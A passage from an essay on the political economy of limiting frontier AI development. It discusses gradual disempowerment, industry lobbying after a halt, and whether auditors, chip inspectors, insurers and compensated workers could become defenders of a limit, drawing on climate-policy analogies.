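Oil states also give mixed evidence. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries, although *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most of their citizens, like most Venezuelans, live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments share a good deal of money with citizens but allow them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it, although Norway still needed its workers.

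The same paper recommends taxing AI use early, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. This reasoning also applies to limits on development. If the thesis is correct, people who want a limit have more power to win one now than they will later.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A limit on frontier AI would be such an interruption. The gradual disempowerment thesis is therefore mainly a reason to expect that a late campaign would fail, and a weaker reason to expect that a coalition that succeeded early would then lose its power.

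### What a halt would leave running

If a halt stopped the training of stronger models but left current ones in use, it would stop some of these trends and only slow others.

| Trend | After a halt on stronger models |
|---|---|
| Job losses | Continue while employers adopt current models, then level off |
| Dependence on AI | Grows, but mostly on models that the limit allows |
| Savings in AI shares | Fall once, then reflect the limit |
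| Lawmakers' understanding | Catches up with a technology that changes more slowly |
| Companies' money for lobbying | Could grow, since they no longer pay for large training runs |

The last of these is a real danger. Imagine a company that takes in $40 billion a year and spends $20 billion serving customers and $25 billion developing new models, for an annual loss of $5 billion. If a halt ended the development spending and sales held steady, the company would make a profit of $20 billion a year, and it could spend a small part of that on a campaign to repeal the halt. Competition would probably take a few years to reduce this profit.

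Job losses might not level off as expected, either, because engineers can get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools or letting it work on a problem for longer. Peter Barnett warns that running models for longer could raise their abilities to dangerous levels, which might force governments to monitor use as well as training. If governments did not trust the monitoring at all, they might have to switch the chips off. Everyone who relied on existing models would then have a reason to join the opposition.

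### Could a limit create its own defenders?

Supporters of restraint can also use laws to create new interest groups. Climate policy is the best-studied attempt to do this on purpose. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in "Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy" (2015) that subsidies for clean industries should come before strict limits on carbon, because those industries will then lobby for the limits. Germany followed roughly this path. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed good prices for renewable electricity, and the manufacturers, farmers and homeowners who invested in wind and solar power went on to defend it.

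A less encouraging example is the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which offered tax credits for clean energy. Much of the resulting investment went to Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal the credits too hastily. In July 2025, Congress ended many of the credits early anyway, and only two House Republicans voted against the bill. Companies had started building factories in the three years since the act passed, but the factories did not yet outweigh party loyalty.

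Limiting AI also doesn't create an obvious product that people would buy voluntarily. A wind farm sells electricity, which people want whether or not they care about the climate, but a company that monitors AI chips can sell its services only to customers who are legally required to buy them.

### Auditors, inspectors and insurers

Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so a new auditing industry may already be forming. But that industry would benefit from development continuing under supervision. If auditors charged $5 million to review each new frontier model, and the six companies each released four models a year, the reviews would bring in $120 million a year, and a halt would end nearly all of it. Auditors would benefit most from a law that required an audit of every new model without limiting how many models a company could build.

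Auditors whom the developers choose and pay also have a reason to be lenient. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. A similar system would make AI auditors more honest and a limit therefore easier to enforce, but it would not give the auditors a reason to want a halt.

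Chip inspectors are in a better position than people who test new models. Under the draft treaty, existing data centers would keep running with monitoring, so inspectors would have work throughout a halt. Peter Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with tamper-proof cameras. A firm with a yearly contract to monitor each cluster would be one of the few businesses to profit from tighter rules, because it would have more clusters to watch when governments lowered the size at which monitoring began.

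The makers of monitoring hardware might be less reliable, because the company best placed to build a location tracker into a chip is the chip's maker. If a tracker sold for $50 and the chip for about $31,000, Nvidia would need to sell about 600 trackers to replace the revenue from one lost chip sale. A law that required independent suppliers would create firms with a clearer interest in enforcement, though they would be tiny compared with Nvidia.

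Insurers could become more powerful. Matthew Barnett proposed mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to a pause, but it could have a similar effect. If the law required $100 billion of coverage for a training run and every insurer refused to risk that much money, nobody could legally train the model. Congress could easily undo this by capping liability, as it did for nuclear power in 1957 when private insurers would not cover the full risk. Insurers also earn premiums from risks they consider manageable, so they would probably prefer careful development to none.

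### Companies and workers who could profit from a freeze

Callander suggests that governments could weaken an industry politically by separating its parts, for example by keeping the businesses with the most money apart from those with many jobs and a popular message. For a training limit, this might mean separating companies that train models from companies that sell access to finished ones. The separation would help only if the sellers had a stake in existing models. A seller that owned the rights to a particular model would gain from a freeze because no stronger model could replace it, while one that could offer anyone's models would still want better ones.

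He also recommends giving a dedicated agency authority over AI early. The Senate's filibuster would give the agency some protection if the industry later grew stronger. Companies could still capture the agency, but it would at least have staff whose jobs depended on overseeing AI.

Governments could also pay those who lose income because of a limit, such as construction workers and towns that expected tax revenue from data centers. The design of the payment matters more than its size, because a yearly payment that ends if the limit ends gives recipients a reason to keep defending the limit, while a lump sum gives them none once they have spent it. Stockpile Stewardship did not give the nuclear laboratories such a reason.

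The source of the money would also affect what recipients want. If a fee on AI use paid for the program, they would want more people to use AI, which is compatible with a ceiling on training. If a tax on the industry's growth paid for it, they might come to want stronger models. A fee on existing chips would avoid some of this conflict, and the inspectors' register would already show whom to charge.

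Building such interests takes time, and the clean energy credits suggest three years is too little. Some of the work could start before there is a limit. Peter Barnett recommends chip tracking, mandatory reports on AI capabilities and research on monitoring hardware, all of which he describes as cheap compared with a halt. Each would employ people who know how to enforce a limit, but until there was one, they would earn their living from an industry that was still growing.
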